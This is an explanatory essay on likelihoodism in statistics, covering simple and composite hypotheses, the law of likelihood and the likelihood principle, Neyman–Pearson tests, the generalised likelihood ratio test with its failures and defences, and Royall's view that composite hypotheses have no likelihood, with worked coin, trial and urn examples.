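# Likelihoodism and composite hypotheses: the generalised likelihood ratio test and models without a likelihood function

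## Simple and composite hypotheses, and what likelihoodists claim

Likelihoodism is the view in the foundations of statistics that data favour one hypothesis over another when they are more probable under the first than under the second, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Likelihoodists do not use prior probabilities, the degrees of belief in each hypothesis from which Bayesian statisticians start. They also give no weight to error rates, which frequentist statisticians use to judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions.

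The idea works only for hypotheses definite enough to give the data a probability, and most scientific hypotheses are not that definite. "The new drug cures more than 20% of patients" is true whether the cure rate is 21% or 90%, but those two rates give a particular trial result very different probabilities. Statisticians routinely handle such hypotheses with the generalised likelihood ratio test, which compares the likelihoods of the best-fitting member of each hypothesis and rejects one hypothesis if the ratio passes a cutoff that keeps false rejections rare. A likelihoodist will object to the cutoff, because on this view error rates have nothing to do with evidence, but then needs another account of what the data show about the 20% claim. Likelihoodists have offered several, and they disagree with one another. Some statistical models raise a deeper problem because they have no likelihood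 function.

### The vocabulary, with one coin

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 12 times and gets 9 heads. Write θ for the coin's chance of heads, and assume the tosses do not affect one another.

The hypothesis "θ is exactly 0.65" is *simple* because it fixes the whole probability distribution of the data, so that every possible run of 12 tosses has a definite probability. "θ is greater than 0.65" is *composite* because it allows more than one distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* uses this pair of examples and adds "either .65 or .75", which is also composite, although it allows only two distributions.

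For any given θ, the probability of 9 heads in 12 tosses is 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³, where 220 is the number of orders in which 9 heads and 3 tails can fall. Before the tosses, one can fix θ and compare the probabilities of different results. Once the result is known, the formula can be read as a function of θ, called the *likelihood function*. It equals about 0.054 at θ = 0.5, 0.195 at 0.65, 0.258 at 0.75 (its peak) and 0.017 at 0.95. These numbers are not probabilities of the values of θ, and they need not add up to one. For continuous measurements, probability densities replace probabilities.

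A *likelihood ratio* is one likelihood divided by another. For θ = 0.65 against θ = 0.5 it is about 3.6, so 9 heads are about 3.6 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The factor of 220 cancels, as does any factor that does not involve θ.

The same calculation does not work for "θ is greater than 0.65", because this hypothesis has no single likelihood to put into the ratio. It includes 0.75, where the likelihood is 0.258, 0.95, where it is 0.017, and values close enough to 1 that it is nearly zero. To get one number, somebody has to pick one of these values or take a weighted average over all of them, and the toss data alone do not determine which value or weights to use.

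A *nuisance parameter* is an unknown that affects the data but is not of interest, and it can make even an exact hypothesis composite. Suppose a clerk records the tosses and gets each one wrong with some unknown chance ε. The chance that a toss is recorded as heads is then θ(1 − ε) + (1 − θ)ε. For θ = 0.65, this is 0.65 if the clerk makes no errors and 0.62 if the clerk errs one time in ten. The hypothesis "θ is exactly 0.65" is now composite because it no longer fixes the distribution of the data. Nearly all real studies have nuisance parameters. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) use "parameter" for everything unknown about the distribution, and note that often only part of it is of interest.

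### The law of likelihood

Daniel Bernoulli gave an example of this way of reasoning in 1777. Either a novice or a master archer has been shooting at a target, and the arrows cluster round the bullseye. Such a cluster would be very improbable if the novice had shot the arrows and much less improbable if the master had, so it favours the master. This reasoning does not assign a probability to the master having been the archer.

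The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), turned the habit into a postulate and named it the law of likelihood. The law, as quoted in *St. Augustine's question* (2022), is that of two hypotheses consistent with what one already knows, "the better supported is that with the greater likelihood". At first, the law only ranked hypotheses by support. Hacking's chapter summary describes it as resting on "mere comparisons of support", and he introduces a measure of the degree of support only four chapters later, using a stronger principle.

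Later writers usually include the degree of support in the law of likelihood itself. In their version, data support A over B if A made the data more probable than B did, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) separates these two parts into a weak law and a strong law. Only the strong law permits comparisons between experiments, such as the claim that a ratio of 20 from one study is stronger evidence than a ratio of 5 from another. Both laws apply only to simple hypotheses.

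The biostatistician Richard Royall gave the law its best-known defence in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). He first distinguished three questions a person may ask about data: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the data as evidence for one hypothesis over another. In his example, a diagnostic test is positive with probability 0.95 in people who have a disease and 0.02 in people who do not. If a patient tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, in favour of disease.

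The law of likelihood covers only the strength of the evidence, not whether to believe that the patient is ill or what to do. If one person in a thousand has the disease, among 100,000 people the test is positive for 95 of the 100 who are ill and 1,998 of the 99,900 who are well, so a patient who tests positive has the disease with a probability of only about 4.5%. What to do also depends on how dangerous the disease is and how unpleasant the treatment is. Yet the positive result is evidence for the disease, and Royall held that its strength is 47.5 whether the disease is rare or common.

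Royall used an urn to set a scale for likelihood ratios such as 47.5. Suppose the urn holds either only white balls or half white and half black, and someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back. Every white ball doubles the ratio in favour of the all-white urn, so three in a row give 8 and five give 32. Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, reports that Royall proposed these as benchmarks, 8 for "fairly strong" evidence and 32 for "strong". The ratio is continuous, and *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) observes that the benchmarks merely help people communicate. On this scale the positive diagnosis is strong evidence. Nine heads in 12 tosses is weak evidence for any other value of θ against 0.5, since even the best-fitting value, 0.75, gives a ratio of only 4.8.

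Hacking came to doubt that a likelihood ratio of 8 means the same thing everywhere. In his 1972 review of *Likelihood*, a book by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, he imagined capturing an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, knowing that the numbers start at 1. If the enemy made N tanks, each number had probability 1/N, so the best-supported total is 2176, and it beats a total of 3000 by a ratio of about 1.4. Two hypotheses about the width of a grating, measured with normally distributed errors, can have exactly the same ratio. Hacking saw no reason to call the support in the two cases equal. Edwards thought scientists would learn what the numbers mean by using them, much as a visitor used to Fahrenheit learns what 30°C feels like. That explains how people might grow comfortable with the scale, but it is less clear that it answers Hacking's question of whether there is a single scale.

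*St. Augustine's question* raises a second complaint. A coin tossed six times lands heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads. A fair coin produces that sequence with probability 1/64, while the hypothesis that God had ordained exactly that sequence gives it probability 1. The likelihood ratio is 64 in favour of the second hypothesis, well past Royall's benchmark for strong evidence, and whatever sequence came up, the hypothesis that God had ordained it would have had the same ratio. Likelihoodists can use Royall's separation of questions to reply that the data do favour the ordained sequence over the fair coin, but that one need not believe in it because it was wildly implausible beforehand. The reply is consistent, but it relies heavily on considerations that likelihoodists leave outside their measure of evidence. The hypothesis was also picked to fit the data after they were seen, and the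 generalised likelihood ratio test likewise picks the best-fitting member of a set.

### The likelihood principle

The law of likelihood is related to, but distinct from, the *likelihood principle*, under which two results with proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence about the parameter, even if they come from different experiments.

Berger and Wolpert illustrate the likelihood principle with the same figures as the coin above, 9 ones and 3 zeros. In one experiment the investigator planned to make 12 observations. In the other the investigator planned to continue until the third zero, which came at the twelfth observation. The likelihood function is 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³ in the first case and 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³ in the second, where the constant is smaller because the last observation had to be a zero. The first function is four times the second at every θ. By the likelihood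 principle, the two results are therefore equivalent as evidence, and the investigator's plan for stopping makes no difference.

A standard significance test treats the two experiments differently. It calculates the probability, if θ is one half, of getting at least as many ones as were observed. If the number of observations is fixed at 12, that means 9, 10, 11 or 12 ones, which occur in 299 of the 4,096 equally probable sequences, giving a significance level of 0.073. If the experiment stops at the third zero, it means 9 or more ones before that zero, and so at most two zeros in the first 11 observations. This occurs in 67 of 2,048 sequences, giving a level of 0.033. (Berger and Wolpert print 0.0338; the fraction is 0.0327.) At the customary threshold of 0.05, the test rejects the hypothesis in the second experiment but not in the first, on the same string of ones and zeros. The significance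 levels differ because they include the probabilities of results that did not happen, and the stopping plan determines which other results could have happened.

Another of Berger and Wolpert's examples makes the conflict starker. Two experiments each have three possible outcomes, and two simple hypotheses, A and B, give them these probabilities:

| Outcome | Experiment 1, if A | Experiment 1, if B | Experiment 2, if A | Experiment 2, if B | Ratio, A to B, in both |
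|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.026 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.73 | 0.803 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.01 | 0.171 | 0.058 |

In the first experiment, the rule "conclude A after outcome 1, otherwise conclude B" is wrong 10% of the time if A is true and 9% of the time if B is true. In the second, it is wrong 74% and 2.6% of the time. A frequentist would therefore report the two experiments very differently. Yet each outcome has the same likelihood ratio in both, so by the likelihood principle outcome 1 is the same evidence whichever experiment produced it. Berger and Wolpert do not deny that the first experiment is the better one to run. The second will most often yield outcome 2, which barely distinguishes A from B. They argue that this matters when choosing an experiment but has no bearing on the evidence once the outcome is known.

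The principle applies only if the unknown quantity is the same in both experiments, the choice between experiments carries no information about it, and the model is fully specified, since otherwise there is no definite likelihood function to compare. Allan Birnbaum derived the principle in 1962 from two assumptions that many statisticians found easier to accept than the principle itself, but the derivation is still disputed. *Strong Likelihood Principle* (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing that likelihood is properly a function of distributions, that parameter values are only labels for them, and that the claim about different experiments then has no distinctive content.

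The likelihood principle determines when two results are equivalent as evidence, but not which hypothesis either of them favours. A statistician who always took the data to favour the hypothesis with the *lower* likelihood could still obey it. The law of likelihood adds that the data favour the hypothesis with the higher likelihood. In its strong form, the law also implies the principle for simple hypotheses, because a constant factor, such as the 4 in the stopping example, cancels in every likelihood ratio.

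### Who the likelihoodists are

So one can accept the likelihood principle without being a likelihoodist, and Bayesians generally do. A Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each value of θ by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaling removes any constant factor, and proportional likelihood functions therefore lead from the same prior to the same conclusion. Berger and Wolpert themselves think Bayesian analysis is the right way to put the principle into practice. (Bayesians can still break it. Harold Jeffreys recommended default priors that differ between the two stopping plans above, and with them the conclusions differ too.)

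Pure likelihoodists use likelihoods without adding prior probabilities. Edwards's *Likelihood* (1972) was the first systematic book to take this approach. Edwards wrote that he had no degrees of belief in the genetic hypotheses he worked with. He wanted to know how a particular body of evidence bore on them, and long-run error rates did not tell him that. He measured support by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that support from independent data adds up. Royall, and after him the biostatistician Jeffrey Blume, developed the approach into what they call the likelihood paradigm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a division of labour in which the scientist publishes the likelihood ratios, and readers who want probabilities for the hypotheses combine those ratios with their own priors.

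Critics find this too little. In *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference* (2012), the philosopher Greg Gandenberger defended Birnbaum's proof of the likelihood principle as valid and its premises as compelling. But he later argued in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* that there is no good way to get from likelihoodist assessments of evidence to beliefs or actions without prior probabilities. A likelihoodist may reply that the method is meant only to measure evidence, but then it is important that it can do so for the hypotheses scientists actually have.

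### A trial with 17 patients

Royall's test case is a small clinical trial in which a new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. The old treatment has a success rate of about 0.2, and the investigators want to know whether the new treatment's rate is above 0.2.

"The rate is 0.2" and "the rate is 0.5" are both simple hypotheses, so the law of likelihood can compare them. But the trial was run to find out whether the rate is above 0.2. That hypothesis is composite because it includes many possible rates, such as 0.21, 0.5 and 0.99, and Royall held that the law, taken strictly, does not determine whether the evidence supports it.

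## The likelihood-ratio test and its extension to composite hypotheses

Frequentist statisticians can test whether the new treatment's success rate is above 0.2. They take the opposite claim, that the rate is 0.2 or less, as the *null hypothesis*, and decide in advance which results will lead them to reject it. The test can err by rejecting a null hypothesis that is true or by keeping one that is false. Its *size* is the probability of rejecting the null when it is true. Its *power* against a particular alternative is the probability of rejecting the null when that alternative is true.

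Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out this theory between 1926 and 1933. Their test for composite hypotheses came five years before their result about simple hypotheses, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, though textbooks usually begin with the lemma and present the test as an extension of it.

### The maximised ratio of 1928

W. S. Gosset, who published as "Student", suggested to Pearson in a letter of May 1926 that a test needs to take alternative hypotheses into account. Neyman and Pearson (1928), in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria*, showed why with eight measurements, all between −1.1 and 1.0. Suppose the null hypothesis is that they come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. All eight lie where that distribution is densest, so a test that rejects only outlying samples would not reject the null. Yet hardly anyone would believe it, because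 a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the same measurements a likelihood about 8 × 10¹⁵ times as high.

Neyman and Pearson therefore compared the likelihood of the null with the highest likelihood that any normal distribution could reach. They then turned to a composite null, in which the mean has a stated value but the standard deviation is unknown. Averaging the likelihood over the possible standard deviations requires a prior distribution, and Neyman and Pearson thought an investigator's prior knowledge was generally too vague to put into numbers. So they maximised the likelihood instead, once over normal distributions with the stated mean and once over all normal distributions.

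With the larger maximum in the numerator, the ratio is (1 + z²)^(n/2), where n is the number of measurements and z is the distance from the sample mean to the stated mean, divided by the sample's standard deviation. Gosset had already based his test on z, so the new method reproduced a test that statisticians trusted.

A likelihoodist looking at Royall's trial is in much the same position, with a composite hypothesis and no wish to use priors. Neyman and Pearson even considered using the ratio alone as their criterion. They objected that it would not show how often they would reject a true hypothesis. For that they needed the ratio's sampling distribution, which describes how it varies over repeated samples. They were also wary of the ratio in tiny samples. Two measurements of 0.4 and −0.6 favour a standard deviation of 0.5 over one of 100 by a factor of about 14,000, but Neyman and Pearson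 would not have given up a well-founded belief that it was 100 on that evidence, since the third measurement might be 50.

### The lemma

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson admitted that they had proposed the ratio "on intuitive grounds" without fully understanding it. They now began from the purpose of a test, which was to provide "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. They did not expect a test to reveal whether any particular hypothesis was true.

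A simple null hypothesis gives each possible result x the probability p₀(x), and a simple alternative gives it p₁(x). A test is defined by its rejection region, the set of results that lead to rejecting the null. The aim is to find the region with the greatest power among those whose size is at most a chosen limit α, such as 5%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the best region consists of the results for which the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a cutoff k, where k makes the size exactly α.

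The proof is short. Call this region R, and let S be any other region whose size is at most α. Set aside the results that R and S share, since they contribute equally to both. Write P₀ and P₁ for the probabilities of a set of results under the null and the alternative. Then

P₁(R only) ≥ k × P₀(R only) ≥ k × P₀(S only) ≥ P₁(S only).

The left-hand inequality holds because every result in R has a ratio above k. The middle one holds because R has size α and S has size at most α. The right-hand one holds because every result outside R has a ratio of k or less. Adding back the results that R and S share shows that R has at least as much power as S.

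The reasoning resembles that of a shopper with a fixed budget. Each result costs its probability under the null and buys its probability under the alternative, so one should buy the results that give the best value until the money runs out. (With discrete data the budget may not come out exactly, and the theory then allows a random choice on the borderline result.)

For the coin tossed 12 times, suppose the null is θ = 0.5 and the alternative is θ = 0.75. The likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null rises with the number of heads, so the most powerful tests reject at the highest counts. Rejecting at 10 or more heads has size 1.9% and power 39%, and no other test of that size has higher power.

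So frequentists have a strong reason for using likelihood ratios that does not depend on intuitions about evidence. But the proof uses a single p₀ and a single p₁. If the null is composite, the probability of wrongly rejecting it may vary among its members, so the size is no longer a single number. Power varies in the same way among the members of a composite alternative, and the region that is best against one member may be poor against another.

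### When one test is best against a whole range

Sometimes the best region is the same for every alternative. Suppose a trial of 17 patients tests the null hypothesis that the success rate is 0.2. Each additional success in place of a failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 if the alternative is 0.5, and by only 1.7 if it is 0.3. In both cases the ratio rises with the number of successes, a property called a *monotone likelihood ratio*, so the lemma gives the same ranking of the possible results. The region "7 or more successes" has size 3.8% and is the most powerful region of that size against 0.3, 0.5 and every other rate above 0.2.

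The null in Royall's trial also includes the rates below 0.2. Seven or more successes are less probable at those rates than at 0.2, so the probability of a false rejection is at most 3.8% across the whole null. Any other test that stays within the limit across the whole null also stays within it at 0.2, so by the lemma it cannot be more powerful. The test is therefore *uniformly most powerful*. *Hypothesis testing*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, gives the same argument for the mean of a normal distribution.

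The frequentist position is strongest when a single region is best against every alternative. Neyman and Pearson pointed out that in this case even exact knowledge of the alternatives' prior probabilities could not improve the test. The investigators in Royall's trial have asked a question about a composite hypothesis, and they have a test for it that is at least as powerful against every alternative as any other test of the same size.

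A single best test may not exist when the alternative includes values on both sides of the null. Suppose the null fixes the mean of a normal distribution whose standard deviation is known. Against higher means, the best test of size 5% rejects when the sample mean is more than 1.645 standard errors above the null value. (A standard error is the typical distance between a sample mean and the true mean.) Against lower means, the best test rejects when the sample mean is more than 1.645 standard errors below the null value. If the true mean is two standard errors above the null value, the first test has power of 64% and the second about 0.01%. No test of size 5% is the most powerful against both higher and lower means.

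Most statisticians would compromise and reject when the sample mean is more than 1.96 standard errors away in either direction, which has power of 52% in the same case. The maximised ratio gives exactly this test. Neyman and Pearson showed that the boundary of its critical region is the envelope of the boundaries of the regions that are best against each alternative. They thought the result met "our intuitive requirements for a good critical region", but did not claim it was best in the sense of the lemma.

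### How the generalised test works

The *generalised likelihood ratio test* (GLRT) follows the same steps whatever the two hypotheses are. In Royall's trial, 9 of 17 patients recovered.

1. Find the highest likelihood under the alternative. Among rates above 0.2 the best-fitting one is 9/17, or about 0.53, and it gives the result a probability of 0.191.
2. Find the highest likelihood under the null. Among rates of 0.2 or less it is 0.2 itself, with a probability of 0.0021.
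3. Divide. The ratio is about 91.
4. Find a cutoff that such a ratio would rarely pass if the null were true. For each member of the null, work out the probability that the ratio passes the cutoff, and make sure that even the largest of these is no more than, say, 5%.

In the trial, 6 successes would give a ratio of 2.9 and 7 would give 7.2, so a test with any cutoff between these values rejects the null at 7 or more successes. The GLRT is therefore the same as the uniformly most powerful test. The 9 observed successes give a ratio of 91, which is far past the cutoff. The exact *p-value*, the probability of 9 or more successes at a rate of 0.2, is 0.0026.

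Many papers put the null's likelihood in the numerator and reject the null when the ratio is small, or compare the null with the best fit anywhere in the model instead of the best fit within the alternative. Neither choice makes a difference when the alternative fits better. Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, stress that the cutoff must be above 1, because rejection requires the alternative to fit significantly better.

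Choosing the cutoff is usually the hard step. Park and Wang (2026), in *A novel finite-sample testing procedure for composite null hypotheses via pointwise rejection*, observe that the distribution of the ratio typically has no workable formula and depends on which member of the null is true. In 1938 Samuel Wilks found an approximation for large samples. Suppose the model has d₁ free parameters and the null imposes equations on them that leave d₀ free. Then, if the null is true, twice the natural logarithm of the ratio approximately follows a *chi-squared distribution* with d₁ − d₀ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of that many independent squared standard normal variables.

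The approximation is the same for every member of the null, so one cutoff works for all of them. It holds because, with many observations, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak, and the position of the peak is roughly normally distributed around the true value. With one parameter, twice the drop in log-likelihood from the peak to the true value is then approximately the square of a standard normal variable. For a test of size 5%, the ratio must exceed about 6.8 when the null fixes one parameter and 20 when it fixes two.

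Wilks' theorem requires a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, different parameter values that give different distributions, and a true value away from the edge of the permitted range. Several common problems break these conditions:

- **Boundaries.** A variance cannot be negative, so a null that sets one to zero puts the true value at the edge. In the simplest such case the best-fitting variance is zero in about half of all samples and the ratio is then 1. The right 5% cutoff for twice the logarithm is 2.71, not the usual 3.84.
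- **Unidentified parameters.** Suppose the null is that a sample comes from one normal population, and the alternative is that it comes from a mixture of two. If the second population's share is zero, its mean has no effect on the data. Maximising over that mean picks up chance clusters, and if the mean has no bounds the ratio grows without limit as the sample grows, even though the null is true.
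- **Small samples.** The theorem describes a limit, and the actual size can be well away from the intended one when there are few observations.

Royall's trial has a small sample, and its null is an inequality instead of an equation. If the rate is exactly 0.2, the success proportion falls below 0.2 in about half of all trials, and no rate above 0.2 then fits better than the null. The approximate p-value is therefore half the chi-squared probability. Twice the logarithm of the ratio is about 9.0, which has a chi-squared probability of 0.0027, and half of that is 0.0013. The exact p-value is 0.0026, twice as large. The unhalved probability is close to the exact p-value only because the error from not halving happens to cancel the approximation's error in this small sample.

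Park and Wang try to close such gaps by testing the members of the null one at a time. They reject the composite null only if an accurate small-sample test rejects every member at a more lenient level, which they derive from large-sample theory. For a one-sided null about a single parameter, the lenient level is twice the intended one. In Royall's trial, they would test each rate from 0 to 0.2 at the 10% level to get an overall 5% test, and would again reject the null at 7 or more successes. In simulations of several awkward null hypotheses, the method's actual error rates stayed close to the intended ones, even in small samples.

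### Worse than ignoring the data

Even with an exact cutoff, the GLRT can be a bad test. The statistician Charles Stein devised an example with only five possible results. The version below uses round numbers. Its alternative is composite because p may be anything from 0 to 1.

| Result | Probability under the null | Probability under the alternative | Highest ratio, alternative to null |
|---|---|---|---|
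| −2 | 0.05 | 0.055 × p | 1.10 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.055 × (1 − p) | 1.10 |

The GLRT of size 10% rejects the null at −2 and at 2, where the maximised ratio is highest. If the alternative is true, the test rejects the null with probability 5.5%, whatever p is. Rejecting the null at random 10% of the time, regardless of the data, would give a power of 10%, and rejecting it only at 0 would give 10.5%. The GLRT fails because it uses the ratio for p = 1 at −2 and the ratio for p = 0 at 2, although p cannot have both values.

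Lehmann (2006), in *On likelihood ratio tests*, found the same failure in a less contrived setting. A single number between 0 and 1 is uniformly distributed under the null. There are two alternatives, one that makes high numbers more probable and its mirror image, which makes low numbers more probable. The GLRT rejects when the number is close to either end. If the curve of the rising density bends downwards, as a square root does, this test has the lowest power of any symmetric test of its size, and that power is below the size. (If the curve bends upwards, the GLRT is the best symmetric test.)

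*Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* uses densities that are powers of x, which make the effect easy to calculate. If the rising density is 1.5 times the square root of x, a GLRT of size 5% rejects below 0.025 and above 0.975, and its power is 4.1%. Rejecting between 0.475 and 0.525 instead gives a power of 5.3%. A number near 1 is much more probable under the rising alternative than under the null, but it is also much less probable under the falling one, which the GLRT ignores because it uses only the larger of the two likelihoods.

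Lehmann saw these cases as examples of a more general problem. When the alternatives are symmetric in the way these two are, a test based on their average likelihood is always at least as powerful as the GLRT. A similar result, with integrals in place of averages, holds for distinguishing a normal distribution from a heavier-tailed one when the centre is unknown. On his account, the lemma "completely vindicates" the likelihood ratio for two simple hypotheses, where nothing is maximised, and the trouble comes from maximising. Lehmann acknowledged that averaging also has a difficulty, because somebody has to choose the weights when no symmetry determines them.

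The differences in power in these examples are small, and so are the likelihood ratios. In Stein's example, no result favours any alternative by a factor of more than 1.1, so a likelihoodist would say that the experiment yields hardly any evidence for the alternative whichever test one uses. But the examples refute the idea that the lemma guarantees the quality of the GLRT.

### Perlman and Wu's defence

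By 1999 statisticians had published a number of tests more powerful than the GLRT, and Perlman and Wu argued that several of them were absurd. In one of their examples, a treatment has two effects, each measured with independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The alternative is that both effects are positive, and the null is that at least one is not. The GLRT of size 5% rejects only if both measurements exceed 1.645. If both effects are exactly zero, this happens with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. The probability is hardly higher if both effects are barely positive, so there, too, the GLRT has less power than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

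The statistician Roger Berger (not the Berger of *The Likelihood Principle*) noticed that one can therefore add results to the rejection region without raising the size above 5%, and so gain power against every alternative. One of Berger's two tests rejects the null for some results arbitrarily close to zero on both effects. The other rejects it for some results in which both measurements are negative, so an investigator using it would sometimes conclude from two negative measurements that both effects were positive. Berger called this second test counterintuitive and perhaps mainly of theoretical interest.

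Perlman and Wu concluded that greater power at a fixed size is sometimes the wrong goal. The new tests gain power only by making more false rejections everywhere in the null, and a comparison at fixed size does not penalise this as long as the maximum false-rejection rate stays at 5%. In another case, the alternative is that a mean lies between −1 and 1. A rival to the GLRT accepts that alternative when the estimated mean is 0 and its estimated variance is 10¹⁰, even though an estimate that imprecise cannot distinguish a mean of 0 from a mean of 1,000. Perlman and Wu do not think the GLRT is infallible, but they recommend it as a reasonable first choice for statisticians who do not use priors.

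This is a good defence of the GLRT against Berger's tests, though it does not work for Stein's example, where the GLRT has less power than random rejection against *every* alternative. The defence is also awkward for the frequentist, because Perlman and Wu agree with the statistician R. A. Fisher that a scientific test should assess the evidence in the data, and they disregard power when it conflicts with that aim. A likelihoodist can accept all of this and still ask why an error rate should set the cutoff.

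### A best test that rejects against the evidence

Royall pressed that question with two simple hypotheses, where the lemma applies in full. Suppose there are 30 trials, the null is that the success rate is 1/4, and the alternative is that it is 3/4. The most powerful test of size 5.1% rejects the null at 12 or more successes. Suppose there are exactly 12. Each success favours 3/4 by a factor of 3, and each of the 18 failures favours 1/4 by a factor of 3, so the likelihood ratio is 3⁶, or 729, in favour of the null. The test therefore rejects the null even though the data favour it by a factor far above 32, Royall's benchmark for strong evidence.

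The lemma guarantees that the results leading to rejection have the highest ratios available, but those ratios need not be above 1. Thirty trials separate rates of 1/4 and 3/4 so well that results favouring the alternative have very little probability under the null. To use up the permitted 5%, the test also has to reject the null on some results that favour it. In return, it misses a true alternative only about once in 100,000 times.

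A frequentist can reply that this is a poor choice of size. Rejecting at 16 or more successes would cut the probability of a false rejection to 0.08% and raise the probability of missing a true alternative only to about 0.3%. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator and never prescribed 5%. They compared the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on how bad it is to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty. If the two errors are equally bad, the test that minimises the sum of their probabilities rejects exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1.

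The more basic reply is that a test is a rule for deciding what to do. If wrongly keeping the null would be much worse than wrongly rejecting it, it can be sensible to act as though the null were false even when the data favour it. Royall could accept this, because he separates the question of what to do from the question of what the data show. The objection then applies to the many scientists who read "rejected at the 5% level" as a report of evidence against the null, a reading that is plainly wrong in this example.

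### The challenge to likelihoodists

So the frequentist has a method for composite hypotheses that often works well, and the likelihoodist has a serious objection to reading its verdicts as evidence. Together they produce a challenge to pure likelihoodism:

1. Most scientific questions are composite, such as whether a cure rate is above 20%, and scientists want to know what their data show about them.
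2. The law of likelihood compares only simple hypotheses, so it does not answer these questions.
3. The GLRT does answer them, and in many problems it answers them well.
4. The GLRT's cutoffs come from the sampling distribution of the ratio, and pure likelihoodists hold that sampling distributions have no bearing on what the data show.
5. Pure likelihoodists must therefore either find another answer or leave most scientific questions unanswered.

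The fourth premise brings back the conflict over stopping plans. If the investigators in Royall's trial had planned to stop at the eighth failure, and that failure had been the seventeenth patient, the maximised ratio would still be 91, but the p-value would be 0.0015 instead of 0.0026.

The third premise is more open to dispute. The GLRT is used to decide whether to reject the null, given the error rates we are willing to tolerate, and a likelihoodist can deny that this was the scientist's question. But rejecting the premise on those grounds does not remove the difficulty, because the investigators still want to know what 9 recoveries in 17 show about rates above 0.2. The objection to cutoffs also does not rule out the ratio of 91, which comes from likelihoods alone, and some likelihoodists propose to keep it as the measure of evidence.

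## The view that most composite hypotheses have no likelihood

Royall rejected that proposal. A composite hypothesis usually gives the data no definite probability, so on his strict view the law of likelihood rightly gives no answer about rates above 0.2. Bickel (2014), in *Model fusion and multiple testing in the likelihood paradigm*, attributes the same restriction to Edwards and says its main motive is to avoid the subjective prior distributions that composite hypotheses seem to need.

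### The height of Jackson or Johnson

The idea goes back to R. A. Fisher, who introduced the term "likelihood" to distinguish it from probability. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but likelihoods do not combine in this way. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, compared the likelihood of "A or B" to "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant. In *The income of Peter or Paul*, the logician Forster (2009) quotes a version of the remark in which Fisher used the title phrase, and sees a parallel with constructive logic, where proving "A or B" requires proving one of the two.

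A simple case shows why likelihoods should not be added. Before anyone has collected any data, every hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, because the empty record is certain under each of them. If likelihoods could be added, "A or B" would have a likelihood of 2, and an experiment with no observations would favour it over a third hypothesis C by two to one.

With a continuous parameter, the counterpart of adding likelihoods is taking the area under the likelihood curve, and the area depends on how one labels the hypotheses. A success rate of 0.5 is the same hypothesis as odds of 1, with the same likelihood. But the rates from 0.2 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.8 cover equal widths, whereas the corresponding odds cover widths of 0.75 and 3. Switching to odds therefore makes the upper range four times as wide as the lower, though the hypotheses and the data are unchanged. Edwards's essay in Hald's *Three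 Contributions to the History of Statistics* (1994) quotes Fisher, who in 1912 already called it "illegitimate" to integrate over an unknown parameter. In *Likelihood*, Edwards attached no meaning to the area under a likelihood curve or to the sum of two hypotheses' likelihoods.

These arguments rule out sums and areas, but not the maximum, which doesn't depend on the labels. Fisher knew of the maximised ratio that Neyman and Pearson had proposed in 1928. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he defined likelihood as a property of any hypothesis that specifies the parameter values. He noted that Neyman and Pearson had tried to extend it to classes of hypotheses, and set the extension aside as outside his subject. Royall gave a fuller argument.

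### Royall's urn

Suppose someone draws five balls from an urn of white and black balls, replacing each ball before the next draw, and all five are black. If a quarter of the balls in the urn are white, the probability of this result is (3/4)⁵, or 243/1024. If half are white, it is 32/1024, and if three-quarters are white, it is 1/1024.

The law of likelihood applies to any two of these hypotheses. The draws favour one-quarter over one-half by a factor of 243/32, or about 7.6, and one-half over three-quarters by a factor of 32. But do they favour the composite hypothesis that the proportion of white balls is either one-quarter or three-quarters over the hypothesis that it is one-half? One-quarter has a higher likelihood than one-half, but three-quarters has a much lower one.

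Probability theory gives a way to calculate how probable the composite hypothesis makes the result, but the calculation needs the prior probabilities of the two members. Write p for the prior probability of one-quarter and q for that of three-quarters. Then

P(no white | one-quarter or three-quarters) = (p × 243/1024 + q × 1/1024) / (p + q).

This is a weighted average of the two likelihoods. It exceeds the 32/1024 for one-half when

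243p + q > 32p + 32q,

which simplifies to 211p > 31q, or p/q > 31/211. The draws therefore favour the composite hypothesis if one-quarter was more than about 0.15 times as probable as three-quarters beforehand, and favour one-half if it was less. If the two were equally probable, the composite hypothesis wins by 3.8. If three-quarters was nine times as probable as one-quarter, one-half wins by about 1.3. Over all possible weights, the ratio runs from 7.6 in favour of the composite hypothesis to 32 against it.

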